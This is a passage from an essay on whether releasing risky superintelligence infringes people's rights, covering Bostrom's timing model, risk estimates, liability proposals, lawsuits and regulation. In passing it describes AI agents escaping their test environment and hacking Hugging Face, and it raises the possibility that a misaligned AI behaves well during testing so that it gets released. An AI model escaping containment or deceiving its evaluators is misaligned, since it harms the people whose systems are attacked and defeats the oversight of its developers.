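### Surgery or roulette?

The most developed case for accepting a large risk is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might cure their diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom therefore compares developing it to having dangerous surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to playing Russian roulette.

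His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. It assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, but would have about 1,400 if they survive the launch, because they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when *x* is below about 97 per cent. This limit depends heavily on how much superintelligence improves medicine. If it only raised remaining life expectancy from 40 to 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent.

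Bostrom then allows for waiting, which gives researchers time to make AI safer but lets people go on dying. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent and research reduces it by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers everyone's risk by a percentage point, but in Bostrom's model 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, so it is better to launch at once. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best wait under his formula is about nine years, by which time the risk will have fallen to about 19 per cent.

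The best delays are usually still fairly short in more complicated versions, where people care less about the distant future or are more averse to risk. Bostrom tentatively advises moving quickly until AGI is possible and then perhaps pausing for a few months or years, when researchers can study the actual system. He also warns that a badly designed pause could backfire, for example by pushing development into secret military programmes.

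The model makes waiting look worse than it is because it assumes that people are equally likely to die at any age, which gives an annual death rate of 2.5 per cent. The actual figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent of the world's population. At that rate, waiting would save more lives in the 10 per cent case than would be lost during the delay, and the best delay would be three or four years. But this only changes the timing, and someone who accepts Bostrom's way of counting will still want to launch at a risk of about 7 per cent.

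The more serious difficulty for a theory of rights is that life expectancy is an average. An AI with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone reduces average life expectancy by the same amount as an AI that is certain to kill a randomly chosen tenth of humanity. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk in his models could be read as the expected fraction of people who die. But killing 800 million people to extend everyone else's lives would clearly violate their rights. So even a large gain in life expectancy can't show, by itself, that a launch respects people's rights.

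The comparison with surgery also leaves out the patient's decision. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, however good the odds. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström expects that most people would refuse to live to 1,000 if it meant accepting even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. He has no survey to support this, and one reader told him that they would accept a 1 per cent chance and seriously consider 20 per cent.

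A defender of Bostrom could reply that this operation has eight billion patients, and nobody can refuse it for themselves alone. If a healthy 20-year-old says no, a dying 80-year-old loses the treatment too. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure.

This is a good reason not to demand unanimous consent, but it doesn't give the 80-year-old a right to a cure that endangers the 20-year-old. An ambulance may speed to hospital because it adds very little to each pedestrian's risk, and it would not be allowed to if each one had a 10 per cent chance of being killed. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal analysis of states' duties to regulate AI, starts from the human right to life but notes that AI may also help to protect it. Thomson, by contrast, holds that nobody has a claim to be saved. On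 her view, the deaths AI might prevent could help to justify infringing a right, but failing to prevent them wouldn't infringe one.

Häggström proposes requiring the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. That would be much fairer than leaving the decision to a few companies, but a majority can waive only its own members' rights. The people who voted no would still have a complaint, although it would be weaker if they had a real say in the decision.

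Bostrom says his models include only the interests of existing people and don't support any particular policy on their own. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that he wouldn't endorse this perspective all things considered. His argument is best understood as showing how large the possible benefits are, which matters to any theory on which benefits can justify infringing a right.

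### How likely is a catastrophe?

Estimates of the risk vary enormously:

- In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, reports that he was responding to a colleague who had resigned and accused the company of recklessness.
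- In August 2025, Häggström judged the current risk to be well into double-digit percentages.
- In 2023, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, gave a range of 10 to 25 per cent, according to the same paper.
- In March 2023, Aaronson gave about a 2 per cent chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity.
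- In a 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treated extinction as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods.

Some sceptics would put the risk closer to one in a million. None of these figures is a measurement, and they cover different periods and outcomes. They also concern AI development as a whole, so the risk from any one release should usually be smaller. Häggström offers no calculation for his own estimate because he thinks the uncertainties are so large that it would only give a false impression of precision.

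Disagreement about the risk doesn't make it negligible. Suppose Burri's conscientious and competent reasoner is 90 per cent confident in the sceptics' estimate of one in a million, and gives the other 10 per cent to an estimate of one in ten. The overall probability is 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.1, or about 1 per cent. To get it below one in 100,000, the reasoner would have to be more than 99.99 per cent confident in the sceptics. Mixing estimates this way gives a lot of influence to anyone who names a high number, so the reasoner first has to decide which estimates to take seriously. But an estimate from the developers' own staff would be hard to dismiss.

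The developers' leaders also cannot claim to be unaware of the risk. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* in 2023, agreeing that reducing this risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A departing employee quoted in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* accuses AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

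### What each theory implies

Suppose a developer releases one AI system that has a given probability of killing all eight billion people and otherwise harms nobody. McCarthy, Smith, Hansson and Nozick developed their theories for other kinds of risk, so the verdicts below are extrapolations from their principles, not positions they have taken on AI.

| Theory | One in a million | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
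| Risk Thesis with weighing | Infringement; large benefits could justify it | Infringement; only enormous benefits could justify it | Infringement; perhaps nothing could justify it |
| Threshold of one in 100,000 | No infringement | Infringement | Infringement |
| Normic threshold | Depends on how the disaster would come about | The same | The same |
| Fair exchange of risks | Allowed if everyone gains a little, fairly | Allowed only if everyone gains substantially, fairly | Allowed only if everyone gains years of life, fairly |
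| Nozick's options | Pay everyone about $10, or prohibit | Prohibit | Prohibit |
| Ban on intentional killing | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, as before, a one-in-a-million risk of death costs each person $10 and humanity $80 billion. On McCarthy's view, a major advance in AI might do enough good to justify that risk, but a slightly better chatbot wouldn't.

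At a 1 per cent risk of death, the cost is $100,000 per person and $800 trillion in total, several times what the world produces in a year. Commercial benefits can't come close to justifying that, but medical ones might. If losing 40 years of life counts as $10 million, a year is worth $250,000. With a tenfold multiplier, a 1 per cent risk would be justified if AI were expected to give each person four extra years of life, and a 10 per cent risk if it were expected to give them forty. Bostrom hopes for much more. But McCarthy thinks that some burdens may be too great for any benefit to outweigh, and a 10 per cent chance of death is a plausible example.

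McCarthy excuses drivers from seeking consent because asking would be too burdensome. This excuse is much weaker for AI developers, who plan their systems over months or years. They can't ask eight billion people individually, but they could seek approval from elected governments or support a public vote.

The High-Risk Thesis, which sets a probability threshold, gives the clearest answers. A one-in-a-million risk falls below McCarthy's illustrative threshold of one in 100,000, so it infringes nobody's right, despite the 8,000 expected deaths. A 1 per cent risk is a thousand times the threshold.

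Song's three principles for permitting a high risk concern consent, reciprocity and preventing disasters. The first doesn't apply, and neither does the second, since most people impose no remotely comparable risk on developers. The third is more promising, because ageing kills far more people than any flood. But diverting a flood is justified partly because there is no time to do anything else. To rely on this principle, a developer would have to show that launching at the current level of risk is necessary, and that a safer launch a few years later wouldn't do nearly as well.

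On Smith's normic account of risk, the answer depends on whether a catastrophe would need special explanation. If a company released ordinary software and everyone died, that would take a great deal of explaining. But Häggström thinks extinction is the default outcome if a company builds a system that can outwit everybody and whose goals the company doesn't know how to control. If he is right, *survival* would need explaining, and the people at risk would have an even clearer complaint than the roulette victim.

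Thorough tests of building materials make a high radon reading abnormal, but good test results may not do the same for an AI catastrophe. Häggström points out that a capable system with bad goals might behave well during testing so that people would release it. If a dangerous system would pass the tests too, passing them doesn't make a later disaster any more surprising. This worry applies much less to a system too weak to deceive its testers or to do much damage if it did. So on the normic view, releasing a superintelligence before anyone has solved alignment infringes everyone's right against being endangered, but releasing a fairly weak model may not infringe anyone's.

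The probability of the catastrophe has little effect on this verdict. Suppose training an AI were like drawing at random from a million possible systems, exactly one of which would kill everyone. The risk would be one in a million, but releasing the AI would infringe everyone's right, just as playing the diluted game of roulette with about 167,000 revolvers would. Now suppose a catastrophe could happen only if five safeguards all failed, each for its own strange reason. On the normic view, there might then be no infringement even if the overall risk were 10 per cent. That is very hard to accept, so Smith has a strong reason to add a probabilistic threshold as well.

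**Fair exchange.** Bostrom's approach helps apply Hansson's criterion by showing how large each exposed person's benefit must be. If we count every year of life equally, someone with 60 years left breaks even on a one-in-a-million risk if AI extends their life by about half an hour. At a 1 per cent risk they need about seven extra months, and at 10 per cent they need six years and eight months. For someone with ten years left, the figures are about five minutes, five weeks and 13 months. A 10 per cent risk could therefore benefit the old while leaving the young worse off, unless the medical advances were very large.

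The benefits must also reach everyone. If new treatments went mainly to rich countries, or most of the profits to a few shareholders, the arrangement would be like putting all five chemical plants in Riverside. Even a good bargain doesn't excuse avoidable risk. Suppose two more years of safety work would cut the risk from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. A young person who gains from a launch today would gain more from a launch in two years, so they have the same kind of complaint as Riverside's residents do when the plant's owner won't install a cheap filter. But a dying person may prefer not to wait, so the conflict is hard to settle by appealing to mutual advantage.

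Nozick's policy of compensating only the injured fails if a catastrophe leaves nobody to pay or be paid. Compensating everyone exposed would cost $10 per person at a risk of one in a million, which a very profitable industry could afford. At 1 per cent it would cost $100,000 per person, which nobody could afford, so prohibition is Nozick's only remaining option. Disagreement about the probability doesn't help the developer much, because Nozick lets the dominant agency stop people from using methods whose reliability is merely unknown. Häggström likewise wants developers to demonstrate that the risk is small before they release a system. Warren worries that Nozick's rule could excuse a great deal of coercion, which is a reasonable concern for methods like reading tea leaves but less persuasive when a mistake could kill everyone.

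An absolute ban on intentionally killing innocent people doesn't apply to AI developers, who don't want anyone to die. An absolutist could instead ban risking everyone's lives, but without a probability threshold this would forbid crossing the street. Tenenbaum's rule that people may endanger a life only for a very significant good is more useful. Building a superintelligence that nobody knows how to align plausibly counts as endangering people, whatever the exact probability. Developers would then need a better reason than profit or curiosity, though curing most diseases would surely qualify.

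### A risk that everyone shares

Unlike the independent risks in the river case, a risk of extinction is correlated. Either everyone dies or nobody does, so each person's chance of death equals the chance that anybody dies.

Two AI systems could each cause 8,000 expected deaths in different ways. The first gives medical advice to everyone on Earth and exposes each person to an independent one-in-a-million risk of a fatal mistake, so it will almost certainly kill thousands of people. The second has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, but will almost certainly kill nobody.

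Theories based only on each person's risk beforehand treat the two systems alike. Thomson's view seems to favour the second, since releasing the first is practically certain to infringe someone's claim not to be harmed. Tenenbaum could compare the first to the shopping trip that releases a virus. People who care most about humanity's survival will strongly prefer the first. So when the probability of harm is low, correlation between people's risks makes a risk of extinction easier to defend to the individuals who bear it, but worse in other respects.

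If AI had a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone at once, each person would bear that full risk, so its developers couldn't use the usual defence of large projects, which is that each person's risk is tiny even if a few people are bound to die. Everyone would be in nearly the same position as the roulette victim, facing one bullet in a ten-chamber revolver. The dispute about whether claims add up then matters much less, because a single person's claim against a 10 per cent chance of death is already about as strong as a claim against a risk can be.

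Developers might point out that they and their families would die too. This is some evidence that they believe the gamble is worthwhile, and it makes them unlike a factory owner whose smoke harms only other people. But a taxi driver who jumps the gap also risks his own life, and his passengers still have a right to refuse.

### Many releases and many developers

A limit on the risk from each release can allow a very high risk overall. Häggström observes that if Altman may release GPT-5 with a 2 per cent chance of destroying the world, the same limit would presumably apply to GPT-6, GPT-7 and every new model from other companies. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving 35 such releases is 0.98 to the power of 35, or about 49 per cent, so extinction is slightly more likely than not. The total risk passes 50 per cent after 69 releases at 1 per cent each, or after seven at 10 per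 cent each. To keep the total risk from 35 releases to 2 per cent, each could carry a risk of at most about one in 1,700.

The risks probably aren't independent, though. Suppose the 2 per cent mostly reflects uncertainty about whether models of a certain kind can be dangerous at all. If the first one proves harmless, that is good evidence that similar models are too, so releasing another adds much less than 2 per cent to the total risk. The calculation then overstates the danger. This is less reassuring when each model is more capable than the last, because a safe record with weak systems is little evidence that strong ones are safe.

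The releases also raise the two-act problem. A theory that assesses each release separately could permit all 35, while one that assesses their cumulative risk could forbid a fairly safe release because of earlier reckless ones. Tenenbaum's example of the dog in the lift offers a partial solution. An AI company that plans to release stronger models every few months is much more like the lift operator than the occasional passenger, so it should have to justify the whole plan as well as the next model.

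But no single company controls the total risk, just as no single owner controlled the smoke from Nozick's 10,000 furnaces. If four developers each create an independent 1 per cent risk, the total is about 3.9 per cent, and a fifth developer raises it to about 4.9 per cent. The fifth can't excuse itself by saying the others would have gone ahead anyway, because it still added about a percentage point to everyone's chance of death.

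A better defence is that a careful developer might take the place of a reckless one. Suppose a reckless company is about to launch a superintelligence with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, but would give up if a more careful company launched first with a 5 per cent risk. The careful company would still infringe people's rights against risk by launching, but it would halve the danger they faced, which might well justify the infringement.

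This defence works only if the rival gives up. If it launches anyway and the risks are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9, or 14.5 per cent, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out. The industry's history gives little reason to expect rivals to give up. According to Häggström, OpenAI's founders acted partly out of distrust of DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI out of distrust of OpenAI. None of the new companies replaced the one its founders distrusted, and all four companies went on building more powerful models.

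## What remedies fit a risk whose harm could never be repaired?

If releasing a dangerous AI system would infringe people's rights, it matters what remedies are available. For most risky conduct, the law makes people pay only after they have hurt someone. That can't work for the worst AI disasters. If everyone died, there would be nobody to pay or be paid, and even a disaster that most people survived could leave the developer owing more than it could pay. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, as before, an engineered pandemic that killed ten million people would cause a loss of $100 trillion, close to what the whole world produces in a year.

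Insurance can't be relied on to compensate for such a harm. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

The threat of having to pay also deters a developer much less than it should. Suppose a company worth $500 billion is about to release a system with a one-in-10,000 chance of causing the pandemic. The expected loss to other people is $10 billion. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $50 million.

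For McCarthy, a guarantee of full payment if harm occurs compensates people for bearing a risk. An AI developer can't offer that guarantee when the harm could never be repaired, so it seems to owe people something before any accident happens. Of Nozick's three policies, that leaves only paying everyone exposed to the risk or prohibiting the act.

### Damages from smaller accidents

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes collecting damages for a catastrophic risk before the catastrophe happens. If a developer's system caused a smaller accident that the developer could afford to pay for, it would also owe punitive damages for having risked a much larger disaster.

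Current US law makes this difficult. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of the proposal, explains that victims have to prove negligence, and that courts can award punitive damages only in limited circumstances, usually when the defendant was malicious or reckless. Weil would relax the limits on punitive damages and apply strict liability, which makes people pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares AI development to blasting and keeping a pet tiger, which are already subject to strict liability. The version he presented at Harvard (2026) would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for systems that have more dangerous capabilities.

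Some made-up figures show how a court could calculate the punitive damages:

1. Estimate the expected harm that nobody could pay for, as it stood when the developer released the system. For the pandemic, this is 1/10,000 × $100 trillion = $10 billion.
2. Estimate how many smaller accidents the same danger was likely to cause. Suppose there was a one-in-ten chance of a single accident, in which AI agents escape the developer's control and do $200 million of damage to other companies' computers. The expected number is 0.1.
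3. Divide the first figure by the second. If the accident happens, the punitive damages are $10 billion ÷ 0.1 = $100 billion, on top of $200 million in compensation.

The developer has a one-in-ten chance of paying the $100 billion, so its expected punitive damages when it releases the system are $10 billion. This equals the harm it could never pay for. It would then be worth it for the developer to spend up to $5 billion on a precaution that halved the risk of a pandemic. The threat of punitive damages can work even if no accident ever happens, as long as the developer takes it into account beforehand.

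Weil would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller accident would also reduce the uninsurable risk. An AI system's misreading of an X-ray would probably not qualify. A better candidate is an attack in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face got in touch. Better containment would have prevented that attack and might also prevent a much worse one.

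Corrective justice gives a reason to object to these sums. The hacked companies lost $200 million, so awarding them another $100 billion would not repair their loss, and the other people whom the developer put at risk would get nothing. This objection to the windfall seems right, but the court could send the money elsewhere. If it divided the $100 billion equally among eight billion people, each would receive $12.50. A one-in-ten chance of $12.50 is worth $1.25, which equals each person's expected loss from the original risk. Paid out this way, Weil's proposal becomes a version of Nozick's policy of paying everyone exposed. It also avoids most of the transaction costs, because nobody has to collect or pay anything unless there is an accident.

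The practical objections are harder to answer. A jury would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and expert estimates of AI risk differ by a factor of many thousands. The award in the example is also 500 times the compensation, and the U.S. Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. A legislature could spare juries from estimating the probability by fixing the amounts in advance, but the awards would then be more like a tax.

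Weil concedes that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents without doing much to reduce the risk of the large one. For example, a developer could train its agents never to break into other companies' computers in situations like the July attack. If the agents still had goals that their developer didn't understand, they would still be dangerous, but there would no longer be break-ins to warn people of the danger.

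The proposal also works as a price only when the risk of extinction is fairly small. A 1 per cent chance of killing everyone is an expected loss of $800 trillion, so if the chance of a smaller accident were again one in ten, the punitive damages would have to be $8,000 trillion. No company could pay that and no insurer would cover it. Liability would therefore be useless against so large a risk unless the law required cover for the full amount. The developer then couldn't legally release the system, which is probably the right result.

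Legal scholars disagree about how large a role liability should play. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulators take over. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people without bearing the cost. Amodei wants liability as well as regulation, but only for developers who fail to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that liability is vital but not enough on its own. That seems right, because someone with a right not to be killed can reasonably want more than a rule that makes killing them expensive.

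### The San Francisco suit

Courts can also act before harm occurs, as an Illinois court did when it closed the Wilsonville waste site. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from building more powerful AI. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the injunction they want would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best one on the day of filing, and from letting AI systems conduct or direct research into more capable ones.

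The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets plaintiffs challenge business practices that break other laws. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege five unlawful practices: building AI that improves itself, developing AGI or superintelligence, deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, deploying systems that hack other people's computers, and deploying systems that can escape control. The plaintiffs also argue that these practices are a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as its health or safety.

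Much of the evidence comes from the companies' own leaders. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 per cent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", and Altman's 2015 statement that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world. These remarks prove that the companies knew about the risk, but not that it is as high as their leaders said.

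Meta declined to comment, and the other companies didn't immediately respond to reporters. By 13 November, no defendant had filed an answer and no court had ruled.

The suit doesn't quite assert a right against being endangered. The Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, so being among the eight billion people at risk isn't enough. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. That loss is real, but it isn't the harm people fear from superintelligence. The nuisance argument is closer, but it concerns a right of the public as a whole, like McKerlie's group rights, rather than a right that each person holds.

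A ruling for the plaintiffs might therefore establish little about rights against risk. If the court objected only to AI agents hacking other people's computers, it would be ruling on ordinary boundary crossings that have already happened. Stopping a company from developing superintelligence that has not yet hurt anyone would be a much clearer case of protecting people from risk. But the remedy the nonprofits want is the one someone with a right against risk would ask for, because it comes before the injury and doesn't put a price on it.

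State governments don't have to show that they lost money. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over the July attack, alleging that the company "misled and endangered the public", and wants an injunction and civil penalties. Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November, but an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would wait for additional safeguards.

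Even a successful suit in San Francisco would bind only five developers. Competitors elsewhere could keep working, and if they were less careful, the total risk might not fall much. A judge would also have to decide when one system is more capable than another, which courts have little experience doing. These are reasons to prefer a general rule made by a legislature, but they don't rule out court action in the meantime.

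### Who may block a training run?

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines such a rule for the US. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and audits, and let independent evaluators work inside the company. The government could block training that was too risky. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

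Amodei rejects a general pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also denies that developing AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers can change the odds by being careful. This is a fair point about the size of the risk, but it also means that if developers aren't careful, the people exposed have the same complaint that Riverside's residents had about the missing filter. Amodei seems to accept something like this, since he announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

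A power to block training works much like licensing. Officials allow some risky projects and stop others, so they still need a standard for which risks are too high. A legislature could simply choose a number, as it does with speed limits. Licensing also gives the public some say, through elected officials.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets its regulator to serve it instead of the public, Axios reported in December 2026 in *AI leaders beg*. The worry is reasonable, because a large company can afford audits and evaluators more easily than a small competitor. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had raised a related concern about Amodei's first essay in September, noting that Anthropic was winning the race its CEO wanted to slow down. But Karpf favours regulation and objects to letting the industry police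 itself.

The risk of regulatory capture is a good reason to design the rules carefully. They could apply only to systems above some level of capability, which would exempt small companies working on weaker ones. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes an earlier Anthropic proposal that would bar evaluators from having financial ties to the developer. Under the proposal, a rating and assignment system would also stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator. But the charge of capture doesn't show that developers may endanger people without permission. A chemical company might profit from a law requiring filters that its competitors can't afford, and its neighbours would still be entitled to clean air.

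AI companies can't easily avoid regulation by agreeing among themselves to slow down. The owners of Nozick's furnaces could try to make such an agreement, but AI developers face a lawsuit alleging that they made an illegal one. This legal risk is part of why a public authority is needed.

### What developers are owed

Nozick's principle that people who forbid a risky act must compensate those the ban disadvantages entitles AI companies to very little, because lost profits don't count. A company that may not train a particular model can still sell its existing ones, and its engineers can find other work. Investors might complain that they invested before the rules changed, but Anthropic, at least, warned its investors in its prospectus that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

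Some users would have a better claim. Suppose a ban took away a system that a disabled man used to communicate. If he had paid $500 a year for it and now had to pay a human assistant $3,000 a year, the people who imposed the ban would owe him the difference of $2,500 a year. The injunction the nonprofits want wouldn't raise this problem, because the companies could keep running their current systems.

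The principle is therefore a weak safeguard against banning too much. A ban on advanced AI would hardly burden its supporters, since most of the harm might fall on patients who die waiting for treatments that AI would have discovered. The principle seems to leave these patients out because nobody has forbidden them to do anything risky, but a legislature should still count their losses.

### Why the right doesn't license private force

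A bystander may knock the revolver out of the roulette player's hand, but it doesn't follow that anyone may use force against developers, even if they infringe everyone's rights in much the same way. McCarthy's rule restricts force to impermissible infringements, but it doesn't make force appropriate against all of them. Defensive force must also be necessary and proportionate, and the person using it needs good enough reason to believe that the threat is real.

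Force is necessary only if nothing less harmful would prevent the danger. The bystander has a second or two, which is too little time to call the police. People who fear AI have months or years, and they can sue, vote, protest, lobby legislators or refuse to work for the companies. These methods are slow and may fail, but the Florida case suggests that they can affect what a developer does. Violence would probably not remove the danger, since other people could continue the same research.

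The roulette player is also the only source of the danger, and the bystander can end it by striking one hand. An AI company has thousands of employees. Many contribute almost nothing to the risk, and some are trying to reduce it. Hurting one of them would do certain and serious harm for a very doubtful benefit. It would be a mistake to justify this by multiplying a tiny reduction in risk by eight billion lives, because nobody can know that the attack would reduce the risk at all. The attack could just as easily increase the risk by driving the work into secrecy or discrediting the people who want AI companies to be more careful.

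Uncertainty about the facts also counts against private force. The bystander knows how many chambers a revolver has, but informed people disagree enormously about the chance of an AI catastrophe. If people were allowed to use force based on their own estimates, someone who thought AI would soon cure ageing could attack the regulators who were delaying it. That person might be as sincere as someone who used force to prevent a catastrophe, and it would be hard to justify a rule that permitted only one of them to act.

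People accused of endangering others also have a claim to a fair procedure. Nozick thinks people may defend themselves against procedures that are unreliable or unfair. Someone who decides alone that a researcher is guilty of endangering humanity, and then attacks the researcher, is like Nozick's "independent", who enforces his own rights and judges guilt by reading tea leaves. In a court or before a licensing agency, the researcher can dispute the evidence, propose safeguards and appeal. The state may use force if a company defies an order, but its officials act under rules that everyone can know in advance and has some chance to change.
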